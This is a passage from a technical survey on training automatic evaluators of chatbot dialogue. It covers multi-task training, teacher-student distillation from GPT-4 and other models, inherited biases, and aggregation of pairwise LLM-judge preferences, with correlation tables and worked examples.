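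Every task has the same layout, with instructions, the material to judge and the correct judgement. In one example, a news article reports that a London council will sell a Henry Moore sculpture, and a summary adds that the sculpted woman sits on a concrete plinth. The task is to judge whether the article supports everything in the summary. The correct answer is no, with the explanation that the article doesn't mention the plinth. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters, on this mixture of tasks. They limited the weight of very large datasets to keep them from dominating training.

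At least one of FLAMe's three versions beat every prompted LLM judge, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on eight of twelve tests. None of the twelve covered open-domain dialogue. FLAMe could also take only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, too few for many long conversations.

### Which tasks help with dialogue?

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of 360 Topical-Chat replies. GPT-4 is the 2023 model, prompted to fill in a scoring form.

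| Evaluator | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, dimensions in sequence | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| UniEval, all dimensions at once | 0.512 | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.456 | 0.535 |
| UniEval, in sequence, no related tasks | 0.478 | 0.579 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.513 |
| Flan-T5, before X-Eval's training | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.298 | 0.436 | 0.214 |
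| X-Eval | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.593 | 0.728 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

With so few replies, differences of one or two hundredths mean little. The clearest effect is on groundedness, where UniEval's correlation drops by 0.135 without the related tasks, more than for any other dimension. Flan-T5, the 780-million-parameter model on which Liu and colleagues built X-Eval, already had a correlation of 0.436 for groundedness before any training in evaluation, but almost none for coherence or naturalness. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because Flan-T5's earlier training included natural language inference. That is plausible, since checking whether a claim follows from a text is similar to checking whether a reply uses the supplied facts, but not to judging whether a reply sounds natural.

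UniEval's developers removed the related tasks one at a time only for summaries. Removing inference caused the largest drop in the score for consistency with the source (from 0.472 to 0.417), and removing the opening-sentence task caused the largest drop in the score for coherence (from 0.546 to 0.498). Removing the questions about acceptable English had little effect on the average. For dialogue, they removed all the related tasks together, so their results don't show which ones helped.

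In X-Eval, removing the scoring exercises from the first round of training lowered the mean correlation from 0.375 to 0.281 on FED and from 0.592 to 0.547 on Topical-Chat. Removing comparisons lowered the correlations less. Removing rankings lowered the FED figure to 0.354 but made almost no difference on Topical-Chat (0.591).

FED was a harder test because its dimensions were new to X-Eval. X-Eval's mean correlation was 0.398 for single replies and 0.485 for whole conversations, compared with 0.455 and 0.573 for GPT-4. Training lowered the correlation on one dimension, flexibility (how well a chatbot adapts to unexpected turns in a conversation), from 0.424 in the original Flan-T5 to 0.324 in X-Eval. UniEval, whose made-up examples all concern single replies, had a mean correlation of 0.030 for whole conversations, which suggests that learning to judge replies doesn't by itself teach a model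 to judge conversations.

X-Eval's lead over GPT-4 on Topical-Chat depends on the correlation measure. It leads in Spearman correlation, but its mean Pearson correlation is 0.540, below GPT-4's 0.575.

FLAMe's closest test to dialogue is the chat part of the RewardBench benchmark, where the evaluator picks the better of two replies to a prompt. Training on the 102 tasks raised accuracy from 89.9% to 94.7%, but GPT-4o reached 96.6% and Llama-3-70B 97.6% without that training. An evaluator could also get 79.1% of the pairs right just by always picking the longer reply.

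Vu and colleagues then trained FLAMe a little further on four sets of preference data, mostly about mathematics, code and harmful content. Its overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.0% to 87.8%, but its accuracy on chat fell to 92.2%. In a separate experiment, they trained a partly trained model on one task at a time, recorded whether each part of RewardBench improved, and gave the helpful tasks more weight. Training on the new mixture gave 87.0% accuracy overall with about 4% of the training examples, but again only 92.2% on chat. They chose the weights using RewardBench, which makes the overall figure look better than it would on a fresh test. Adding or reweighting tasks can therefore improve an evaluator overall while making it slightly worse at judging conversation.

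### Labelling conversations automatically

A model can also create more training data by labeling conversations that no one has rated. *MDD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2021) began with a teacher model trained on DailyDialog++, which contains 11,429 everyday conversation openings. Each opening has five suitable replies, five random ones and five "adversarial" ones, which people wrote to share words or ideas with the conversation without fitting it. For example, "My bed is too soft" would be an adversarial reply to someone who says her cat is hiding under the bed. The teacher learned to sort replies into these three groups.

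Zhang and colleagues then took conversations from four collections, covering small talk, assigned personas, emotional situations and factual topics, and produced many variants of each reply. They translated replies into German and back, had chatbots write new ones, shuffled or dropped words, blanked out phrases for a model to fill in, and borrowed replies from other conversations. The teacher labelled each variant, and the researchers kept only labels with at least 70% confidence. This left about 2.6 million examples, and they trained a second model, the student, on 600,000 of them.

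The student was trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, to predict hidden words in the conversations, and to give the same answer when the reply was slightly altered. Its score for a reply is the probability it assigns to the "relevant" group. Across six test sets, the mean Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.371 for the teacher and 0.476 for the student. Most of the gain came from the labels, which alone raised the correlation to 0.442. On Topical-Chat replies, which differ greatly from the teacher's everyday conversations, the correlation rose from 0.218 for the teacher to 0.520 for the student. On Twitter replies, which resemble none of the four collections, it fell from 0.249 to 0.227.

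Adding conversations without the teacher's labels didn't have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues retrained three older evaluators on the same four collections, using each evaluator's own method for making bad examples, the mean correlation fell for USR (0.358 to 0.317) and GRADE (0.394 to 0.379) and rose slightly for USL-H (0.347 to 0.369). The filtering and labelling evidently mattered more than the extra text. They also limit the student, which learns to judge little more than relevance. For example, it gave a high score to "I don't know" where people had judged this reply inappropriate.

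For xDial-Eval, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar approach to larger language models. They started with two existing training sets that automatic rules had produced from human conversations: a set of relevant and irrelevant replies, and a set of coherent and incoherent conversations. They translated both into nine more languages, sampled 200,000 examples and wrote each as an instruction with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. In one example of the format, a chatbot asks whether the user has cleaned up after a sick dog. The user says she has, but the chatbot asks again. When the model is asked whether this conversation is coherent, the correct answer is "No".

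They fine-tuned several models of about seven billion parameters each on these examples and computed scores with the same ratio of probabilities as UniEval. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2-7B's mean Pearson correlation with human relevance ratings of single replies, across ten languages, from 0.064 to 0.465. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT reached 0.424 with prompting alone.

Training helped less with rating whole conversations. LLaMA-2-7B's correlation rose from 0.121 to 0.386, but Alpaca-7B, which had already been trained to follow general instructions, went only from 0.336 to 0.339. In English, Alpaca-7B's correlation fell from 0.441 to 0.420. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the made-up examples teach such models little new about coherence. Shuffled or spliced conversations are easier to recognise than the faults real chatbots produce.

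### Collecting new human ratings

For *RADE*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) hired 40 annotators to rate chatbot replies in 10,112 dialogues: 2,090 from Twitter, 4,022 about emotional situations and 4,000 with assigned personas. At least three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and Shi and colleagues combined these ratings into an overall score. The annotators could see a human-written reply with its own score, which gave them a common standard.

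Unlike the others in this section, the evaluator also needs such a reference reply. It treats the reference and the chatbot's reply as competitors, and the two don't have to be similar. It learns three tasks at once: scoring each reply, ranking the replies, and generating the reference reply from the dialogue history alone. The last task is meant to teach it what suitable replies look like.

The ranking task has its own penalty. If people preferred the chatbot's reply, the penalty is

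−log(eᵃ/(eᵃ + eʰ))

where a is the predicted score of the chatbot's reply and h is that of the reference. With a = 4 and h = 3, the right order, the penalty is 0.31. With the scores reversed, it is 1.31. If people preferred the reference or rated the two equally, the penalty is zero whatever the model predicts, so this task only corrects errors in one direction.

Shi and colleagues first trained RADE on 54,438 examples from older rated datasets. Its Spearman correlations were then 0.491 on the Twitter dialogues, 0.601 on the emotional dialogues and 0.390 on the dialogues with personas. Training on the new ratings raised them to 0.569, 0.849 and 0.465. The additional tasks also helped. On the emotional dialogues, the correlation was 0.756 without the ranking penalty and 0.740 without the training in writing replies.

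The test replies came from the same pool of seven chatbots as the training replies, an advantage a developer with a new chatbot wouldn't have. On two sets of replies that RADE had not trained on, its correlations were 0.466 and 0.465. It beat USR on both, but the older USL-H, which learned without human ratings, reached 0.523 on the second set. A smaller collection of ratings might have worked nearly as well. Shi and colleagues still measured a correlation of 0.806 when they used 1,200 emotional dialogues for this final training instead of about 3,000. New ratings are therefore most useful for judging familiar kinds of chatbots and conversations, and even about a thousand can help.

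### Does special training still beat a good prompt?

The results in which trained evaluators beat prompted models on dialogue are from 2023, and the prompted models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Prompted models have improved greatly since then, and one as strong as Claude Opus 5 would probably beat the small evaluators of 2023. It is not known whether a newly trained evaluator would beat Claude Opus 5 on open-domain dialogue.

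Newer multi-task evaluators tend to start from stronger models and use different training methods. FARE, from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), has versions with 8 and 20 billion parameters and focuses on judging reasoning. The smaller version performs competitively with larger specialised evaluators. The larger one set a new standard among evaluators that users can run on their own machines, though this is a narrower achievement than beating the best prompted models. FARE can also serve as a starting point for an evaluator of one kind of text, which would suit dialogue.

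Some projects use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good judgements. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained image judges only on yes-or-no questions about single images, then tested them on comparing two images by the same criteria. A judge trained to copy correct answers did badly, while one trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning did much better. If this holds for conversations, an evaluator trained only to rate single replies may fail when a developer asks it which of two chatbots is better, even if its training covered many tasks.

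Training on more tasks also doesn't help if the evaluator applies the wrong standard. *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (2025) describes a test in which a small Qwen model wrote its own principles for marking school essays and then applied them. Its marks differed from people's mainly because it used different standards. The remedy was to give the evaluator learned scoring rules and use reinforcement learning to train it to apply them.

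Small trained evaluators are now easier to justify by their cost and repeatability than by their accuracy. OmniScore, from *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), has fewer than a billion parameters and always gives the same score to the same text, which a prompted model may not do. It was trained on synthetic data in 107 languages, and its human-rated test set covers six. Its developers present it as a complement to LLM judges. It rates informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness, which leaves out much of what matters in conversation, such as empathy and engagement.

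## How does an evaluator learn to write explanations?

Human ratings of conversations seldom come with written reasons. Mendonça and colleagues list four datasets that researchers often use to test evaluators, including those for FED and USR, and none contains explanations. Paying people to write explanations would make the ratings more expensive, so developers usually rely on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to produce explanations like those of a stronger "teacher" model.

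At least one competition, DSTC12, admitted only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to encourage methods that don't rely on GPT-4 or Claude (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025).

During training, the student reads the conversation, the reply and the start of the teacher's text, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

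where x is the conversation with its reply and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's explanation and rating. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The rating is a single token, while the explanation may have thirty, so nearly all the terms in the sum concern the explanation. A student can therefore cut its loss a good deal by copying the teacher's usual phrases, without becoming a better judge.

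### GPT-4 as the teacher

SODA-EVAL applies this method to open-domain dialogue. Mendonça and colleagues took 10,000 of the longest dialogues in the test part of SODA because they expected long dialogues to contain more contradictions. In March 2024 they gave GPT-4 each reply with its history, a list of fault types and two worked examples. They told GPT-4 to list and describe every fault in the reply and ignore faults in earlier turns. It then gave a rating from 1 to 5 and a comment of at most 25 words. The team asked for the faults first because this order had produced better evaluations in early trials.

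In one dialogue, a customer asks for a completely different haircut. The stylist suggests a shorter style and adds that they can always go longer if the customer has second thoughts. GPT-4 marked this as a common-sense fault, rated the reply 2 and commented, "The response contains a logical error regarding haircuts."

GPT-4 sometimes reported faults that weren't on the list. It often flagged pronouns that didn't match a speaker's name. These mismatches arose because SODA's developers had replaced names at random for variety but left the pronouns unchanged. GPT-4 also flagged unsupported assumptions and narration inside a spoken turn. Mendonça and colleagues gave these faults their own categories so that users could filter them out. They also checked the 142 faults that remained under "other" by hand, moving some to an existing category and deleting 35% because nothing was wrong with the reply.

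The result was 122,648 rated replies, though one table in the paper misprints the total as 132,648. GPT-4 cost about $0.13 per dialogue, or roughly one cent per reply. The team estimated that a human annotator would cost $0.30 per reply, assuming 72 seconds of work at $15 an hour. At these rates, the whole collection cost about $1,300, compared with about $37,000 for human annotators.

GPT-4 gave 80.7% of the replies the top rating of 5. An evaluator that always answered 5 would match GPT-4 just as often, so the share of exact matches would be a poor test of a student model.

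Human annotators accepted 86% of GPT-4's findings on average, but acceptance varied by type of fault. The majority of annotators agreed with 92% of the findings that a reply had no fault, 77% of the coherence faults, 73% of the common-sense faults and 61% of the repetitions. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were false alarms. The repetition figure comes from only 18 replies, and the guidelines printed in the paper define repetition as inferring information that the dialogue doesn't contain, which describes a different fault. If the annotators worked from that text, 61% may be too low.

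The 100% score for engagement faults is not evidence that people shared GPT-4's opinion, because under the guidelines, annotators were to check only objective faults, and engagement counted as subjective.

### What the students learned

Mendonça and colleagues split the collection by dialogue into 85,876 replies for training, 24,535 for validation and 12,237 for testing. They fine-tuned six small models to write a short assessment and a rating for each reply. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so one graphics card was enough for each model.

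The table shows Spearman correlations with GPT-4's ratings of the test replies, and BLEU scores (out of 100) that compare each model's explanations with GPT-4's. The "before" columns give each model's best result with up to five examples in the prompt.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.10 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
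| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.12 | 0.41 | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.23 | 0.49 | 6.3 | 31.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.59 | 21.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 9.8 | 40.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.30 | – | 2.1 | – |
| UniEval | 0.13 | – | – | – |

Every student model improved, and even the smallest Qwen model outperformed GPT-3.5-Turbo. Phi-3-mini did best, ahead of Llama-3-8B, which is about twice its size. (The paper's running text labels Phi-3-mini's 0.59 a Pearson correlation, but the Pearson figure is 0.63.) UniEval, which was trained on shuffled words and replies taken from other dialogues, had a correlation of only 0.13 on dialogues whose faults are mostly contradictions and common-sense errors.

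All of these figures measure agreement with the teacher, not with people. On 100 of the test replies, GPT-4's own ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the average of five people's ratings, before those people saw GPT-4's list of faults and revised their scores. If two correlations among three sets of scores are a and b, the third can lie anywhere within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. With a = 0.59 (Phi-3-mini and GPT-4) and b = 0.73 (GPT-4 and people), Phi-3-mini's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.98. The extremes are unlikely, but the correlation depends on how much of the judgement Phi-3-mini learned from GPT-4 is shared by people.

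### Are the explanations right?

The BLEU scores rose sharply, but they are a poor measure of the explanations' quality. "The response contains a logical error regarding clothes" shares seven of eight words with GPT-4's comment on the haircut and scores 84, although it names the wrong problem. "Cutting hair can't make it longer" identifies the problem exactly but scores 0 because it shares no words with the comment. A stock phrase of approval is also enough to score highly on the many replies without faults.

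Mendonça and colleagues read the explanations for the 200 replies that annotators had checked. They counted an explanation as valid if it was fluent and named every fault in the reply, using GPT-4's list of faults as a guide. For replies with faults, fine-tuning raised Phi-3-mini's share of valid explanations from 27% to 49%. When they excluded engagement faults, fine-tuning raised the share from 62% to 77%.

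Models with higher BLEU scores didn't always write more valid explanations. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had a higher BLEU score than Phi-3-mini but fewer valid explanations (40% for replies with faults). GPT-3.5-Turbo had one of the lowest BLEU scores, but it had the most valid explanations (36%) of the four models checked without fine-tuning.

The manual check is much better evidence than BLEU, though it still depends on GPT-4's list. A student gets credit for repeating a complaint about engagement that people might reject, and none for finding a real fault that GPT-4 missed. The best student still missed at least one listed fault in half of the faulty replies.

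In *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026), which covers spoken dialogue, human experts similarly compare a model's reasoning with a reference analysis and score the match from 1 to 5. They consider whether the model identified the right events, such as interruptions or delays, whether it missed any important ones, and whether it justified its score logically.

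### Do the students work on other conversations?

Mendonça and colleagues also tested three students on replies from FED and from the Topical-Chat part of DSTC10, a 2021 competition. People had rated these replies for overall quality, and the figures are Spearman correlations with those ratings.

| Model | FED before | FED after | DSTC10 before | DSTC10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.449 | 0.491 | 0.331 | 0.355 |
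| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.319 | 0.376 | 0.208 | 0.273 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.504 | 0.450 | 0.308 | 0.348 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.586 | – | 0.406 | – |

Fine-tuning helped in five of the six cases, but by no more than 0.065, compared with gains of 0.19 to 0.30 on SODA-EVAL. In the sixth case, Llama-3-8B got worse on FED. Phi-3-mini's gain on FED depends on the measure, since its Pearson correlation fell slightly, from 0.528 to 0.514.

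Much of what the students learned therefore seems to apply only to GPT-3.5's dialogues and GPT-4's way of rating them. The two older tests also put the students at a disadvantage, because the replies come from weaker chatbots with different faults and the annotators had different guidelines. Neither test shows how well the students judge a modern chatbot by human standards.

### Writing faulty replies on purpose

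In *ECoh* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), the teacher model wrote new replies instead of judging existing ones. For each conversation history, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a coherent reply and a deliberately incoherent one, with a short explanation for each. The histories came from everyday conversations in English, German, Italian and Chinese. The stronger GPT-4 wrote the replies and explanations for the test set, which also included French and conversations with assigned personas. The whole collection, GenResCoh, has more than 130,000 replies. Linguists checked 100 of GPT-4's examples and found over 97% appropriate.

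In one example, a customer who bought a dress a size too large asks to exchange it for a smaller one. In the good reply, the shop assistant agrees, provided the customer brings the receipt. In the bad reply, the assistant is delighted and hopes the dress fits perfectly. Older evaluators trained on randomly chosen bad replies, such as a request for a book about law, which are easy to spot because they are off topic. The bad reply about the dress is harder to spot because it is on topic, even though it makes no sense.

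ECoh is a family of fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models that answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a reply is coherent. They write the explanation first because a language model produces text in order, so the answer can depend on the explanation but not the other way round. (SODA-EVAL's prompt puts the faults before the rating, which has the same effect.)

The smallest ECoh model, with half a billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.945 on the GPT-4 test set, averaged over the languages. GPT-3.5-Turbo, its teacher, reached 0.910, and UniEval reached 0.500. Always answering "Yes" gives 0.333. When trained on English alone, the same small model reached 0.878, so the other languages helped. The largest model, with four billion parameters, reached 0.960 on French persona conversations without any French in its fine-tuning data.

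A student can beat its teacher here because the labels don't depend on how well the teacher judges replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked to write an incoherent reply, so the label was usually right even if the model would have missed the same fault in a reply it hadn't written. In SODA-EVAL, the labels are GPT-4's judgments, so each of its mistakes becomes a wrong label.

The drawback is that faulty replies written on request may not resemble the ones chatbots produce by accident. On FED, none of the ECoh models had a correlation above 0.30 with human ratings of relevance, compared with 0.40 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.51 for GPT-4. Mendonça and colleagues note that FED contains few replies that are relevant but incoherent, the kind ECoh learned to catch.

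The ECoh and SODA-EVAL projects both fine-tuned Qwen1.5-4B and tested it on FED's ratings of overall quality, so their results are roughly comparable. ECoh's version had a Pearson correlation of 0.25 with those ratings, and SODA-EVAL's had 0.39. Without fine-tuning, the model's correlation was 0.12 with ECoh's yes-or-no question about coherence and 0.37 with SODA-EVAL's request to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Most of SODA-EVAL's lead therefore came from using a question better suited to this test. Fine-tuning raised the correlation more for ECoh, though from a very low start.

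ECoh's explanations were also worse on FED. GPT-4 graded them from 1 to 5, and the average for the 1.8-billion-parameter multilingual model fell from 4.24 on GenResCoh to 3.50 on FED. The GenResCoh average may be too high, because GPT-4 had also written the reference explanations for that test.

In one FED conversation between two people, one says he is refactoring code. When the other asks what that is, he jokes that he doesn't even know what he is doing. ECoh wrongly called this reply a contradiction. Mendonça and colleagues found that ECoh tends to reject human replies that aren't directly helpful. They suggest adding human replies to the training data, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all the good examples. That may not be enough, since GPT-3.5-Turbo and the original Qwen models made similar mistakes.

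In another case, a speaker who may have heatstroke says she feels relaxed, and her partner suggests finding some shade. ECoh output "No", with the explanation that going indoors contradicted her feeling relaxed. This explanation is useful because it lets a developer see at once that the "No" is wrong.

### Newer ways to make the training data

Since 2024, developers have combined these approaches and applied them to related tasks. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) concerns breakdowns, the points where a conversation goes wrong. Its English and Japanese training data already had a label for every turn, so a larger teacher model, such as Llama-3.3 70B, only had to explain each label. A small student model learned to give both the label and the explanation. This keeps the teacher's errors out of the labels, but the teacher also has to justify any labels that are wrong.

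*RankJudge* (2026) is closer to ECoh but uses longer conversations. Each conversation is about a reference text and contains either no planted fault or one from seven categories. A judge based on Qwen3.5-4B writes an analysis, gives a score from 1 to 10 and marks whether the conversation contains a fault.

In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of spoken replies on both kinds of labels. For qualities such as helpfulness, they converted GPT-4's existing scores into comparisons and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite GPT-4's explanations to match the comparisons. For tone of voice, they synthesized speech with the right or the wrong emotion, so they knew each label in advance. A language model then wrote an explanation to fit the label.

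They also tried reinforcement learning with rewards for an accurate score and the right format, but not for a sound explanation. In 39 of the 100 resulting judgements they read, the explanation contradicted the score. Fine-tuning on written explanations gave better agreement with the correct comparisons, and human checkers found that the final model's explanations matched its verdicts in 91% of cases.

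An evaluator's teacher can be another version of the same model instead of a stronger one. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge that compares two replies learns from a version of itself whose prompt contains written feedback on the comparison. The judge being trained has to learn to reach the same judgement without seeing the feedback. The quality of the training then depends on who wrote the feedback.

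### What does a student inherit?

A student model learns its teacher's preferences along with its skill. GPT-4, for example, tends to mark short replies such as "sure" as unengaging. Fine-tuning raised the share of valid explanations from its student, Phi-3-mini, by 22 points when engagement counted and by 15 when it didn't, which suggests that the student learned GPT-4's preferences as well as its ability to spot contradictions. Similarly, an evaluator based on Qwen3-8B in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) named "insufficient detail" too often as the reason for a user's dissatisfaction, even when the user had chosen another reason.

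A student that copies GPT-4 also learns to miss the faults that GPT-4 missed. In an earlier small experiment on SODA dialogues, Mendonça and colleagues found that GPT-4 struggled to detect real faults. The later check of SODA-EVAL found mostly false alarms rather than missed faults, but it may have overlooked some missed faults because annotators who start from a list can more easily reject a wrong entry than notice a missing one.

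Students can inherit a preference for their teacher's writing. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that student judges ranked replies by their teacher too highly. To find the source, the researchers kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had chosen the same reply, so that the two teachers' data differed only in the written feedback. They concluded that both the labels and the feedback contributed to the bias, so correcting the labels alone would not remove it. A student of GPT-4 is therefore a poor choice for comparing an OpenAI chatbot with a rival's.

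Adding more training data from the teacher model can improve some of an evaluator's judgments and worsen others. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) added distilled examples to the training of a Llama 3.1 8B model that judges tutoring conversations. On the strict version of the test, F1 for judging whether the tutor located the student's mistake rose from 49.5 to 61.5, but F1 for judging whether the student could act on the advice fell from 58.2 to 55.2.

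In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied inheritance more closely, in a judge that compares two Japanese or Spanish renderings of a line of English speech. Their student improved with more machine-written examples up to about 8,000, then got worse with the full set of more than 10,000. They also compared two teachers, one of them a large general model. That model's student picked the better recording more often than the other teacher's student (73.8% against 71.7%), but did worse on separate qualities such as emotion and timing (macro F1 of 44.6% against 52.2%). It also wrote much longer explanations, which listeners preferred more often, mainly when at least one of the verdicts was wrong.

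Huo and colleagues reduced such errors by correcting the teacher before training the student. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated two recordings equal on a given quality only 19.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people. The team used 315 comparisons labelled by people to identify acoustic measurements that predicted human verdicts, such as differences in duration, and gave Gemini the resulting probabilities as hints that it could overrule. This raised Gemini's macro F1 on the separate qualities from 42.3% to 48.5% but made no detectable difference to its choice of the better recording.

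Text chat has no obvious equivalent of these measurements, since no simple instrument detects a contradiction. But developers can still use a few hundred human labels to find which of the faults a teacher model reports are rejected by people. In SODA-EVAL, annotators rejected about a quarter of the coherence faults they checked, so a developer could have people or a stronger model recheck those labels before training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing the trained student on independent human annotations, because a student can inherit its teacher's bias toward long replies or toward whichever reply comes first.

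## How is an evaluator trained from preferences?

GPT-4 gave 80.7% of the replies in SODA-EVAL the top rating of 5, so two replies drawn at random would both have a 5 about 65% of the time (0.807²). A student model can't learn from two equal ratings which reply is better. A judge that reads both replies together may still prefer one, and developers can train an evaluator on such preferences.

Comparing conversations also avoids disagreement about the rating scale. Suppose a strict annotator would give two conversations a 2 and a 3, and a lenient one would give them a 4 and a 5. Both prefer the second, but if the lenient annotator rates only the first and the strict one rates only the second, the worse conversation gets a 4 and the better one a 3. When one person compares the two, their strictness affects both equally and cancels out.

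LLM judges comparing two conversations may favour the one they read first, and people who agree that one is warmer and the other more accurate can still disagree about which is better. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly, and 600 conversations already form 179,700 pairs. An evaluator therefore has to turn a limited number of comparisons into a score for each conversation, so that it can also rank conversations nobody has compared.

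### From comparisons to scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a widely used method for this in 1927. Thurstone's model assumes that the perceived quality of each item varies randomly around a fixed average. Tang and colleagues use it in MTDEval, their evaluator of whole conversations. They write f(x) for the average quality of conversation x and give every conversation the same standard deviation, σ. If the two qualities vary independently and follow normal distributions, their difference is also normal, with mean f(B) − f(A) and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The probability that conversation B is better than conversation A is then

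P(B beats A) = Φ((f(B) − f(A))/(√2σ))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. With σ = 1, equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives Φ(0.707) = 0.76, and a gap of 2 gives 0.92. If B scores one point more than A, and C one point more than B, the model predicts that C would beat A 92% of the time, even if no judge has compared them.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Doubling both the scores and σ also leaves the predictions unchanged, so Tang and colleagues can set σ to 1. The scores therefore rank conversations without showing whether any of them is good.

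The closely related Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 then gives a probability of 0.73. RADE's ranking penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability.

### Five judges and 11,331 pairs

MTDEval is meant to combine the judgement of several large models in one small evaluator. To build its training set, P2-MTD, Tang and colleagues filtered a collection of 831,000 Chinese conversations and translated the selection into English. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote alternative replies to the same user messages. Paired replies differ in length by at most ten words, which gives judges little chance to favour the longer one.

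Five LLM judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then compared the two versions of each conversation. They answered "A", "B" or "Fair" (a tie) for each of the ten dimensions and for overall quality. The judges also saw each pair in the opposite order, and Tang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all five judges gave consistent answers both times. After they balanced the answers, 11,331 pairs remained.

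None of the judges had written any of the replies, a precaution against models' tendency to prefer their own text. But GPT-4o judged replies by GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these judges could still have favored the style of their own model family.

The user's messages are the same in both versions of a conversation, so they can't be adapted to each chatbot's replies. In an example from Daily-MTD, the team's human-rated test set, the user asks what time it is. One chatbot answers that it is 2:50 AM, and the other explains that it can't provide real-time information. In both versions the user then exclaims at how late it is, which makes no sense after the second reply. An evaluator can learn little from pairs like this about how well a chatbot recovers from a misunderstanding.

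MTDEval builds on ArmoRM, a version of Llama-3-8B that another team had trained as a reward model, which scores replies to predict which ones people prefer. ArmoRM's layers turn the conversation into a vector, and a small neural network turns the vector into scores. Tang and colleagues trained only the small network. They made one version for overall quality and another for the ten dimensions.

### How much weight each judge gets

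The judges sometimes disagree, and some are more reliable than others. MTDEval describes each judge's reliability on each dimension with two probabilities. The hit rate, α, is the probability that the judge picks B when B is better. The correct-rejection rate, β, is the probability that the judge picks A when A is better. The training data doesn't contain the true answers, so MTDEval estimates α and β while learning to score conversations.

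Suppose conversation B's current score is 1 higher than conversation A's, which gives B a 0.76 probability of being better. A judge with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8 picks B, and another with α = 0.7 and β = 0.6 picks A. The table gives the probability of each pick in each case.

| | If B is better | If A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 picks B | 0.9 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Judge 2 picks A | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
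| Both picks | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Multiplied by the probability from the scores | 0.27 × 0.76 = 0.205 | 0.12 × 0.24 = 0.029 |

The two results in the last row add up to 0.234, the likelihood of the judges' picks. B's share of this total is 0.205/0.234, so the picks raise the probability that B is better from 0.76 to about 0.88. The second judge's pick of A counts for less because that judge is less reliable.

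Training adjusts the scores and the reliabilities to minimise the negative log-likelihood, summed over all pairs and dimensions. In this example, the picks are more than twice as probable if B is better (0.27 against 0.12), so training widens the gap between the scores. A judge whose picks often conflict with the scores that the other judges support ends up with lower reliabilities and less influence.

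The general approach is older than LLM judges. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) ranked items from crowdworkers' comparisons while estimating each worker's quality. *Blind Image Quality Assessment by Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used almost the same likelihood as MTDEval. In that study, nine existing programs for judging image quality compared more than 400,000 pairs of images, and a small network learned from their answers.

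That network outperformed three of the programs that had labelled its training data, but it did badly on unfamiliar kinds of distortion. On one set of images, its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with human ratings, while the three programs, which also judged images without seeing an undistorted original, had correlations of only 0.527 to 0.815. On another set, which included fifteen kinds of distortion missing from the training data, the network's correlation was only 0.578.

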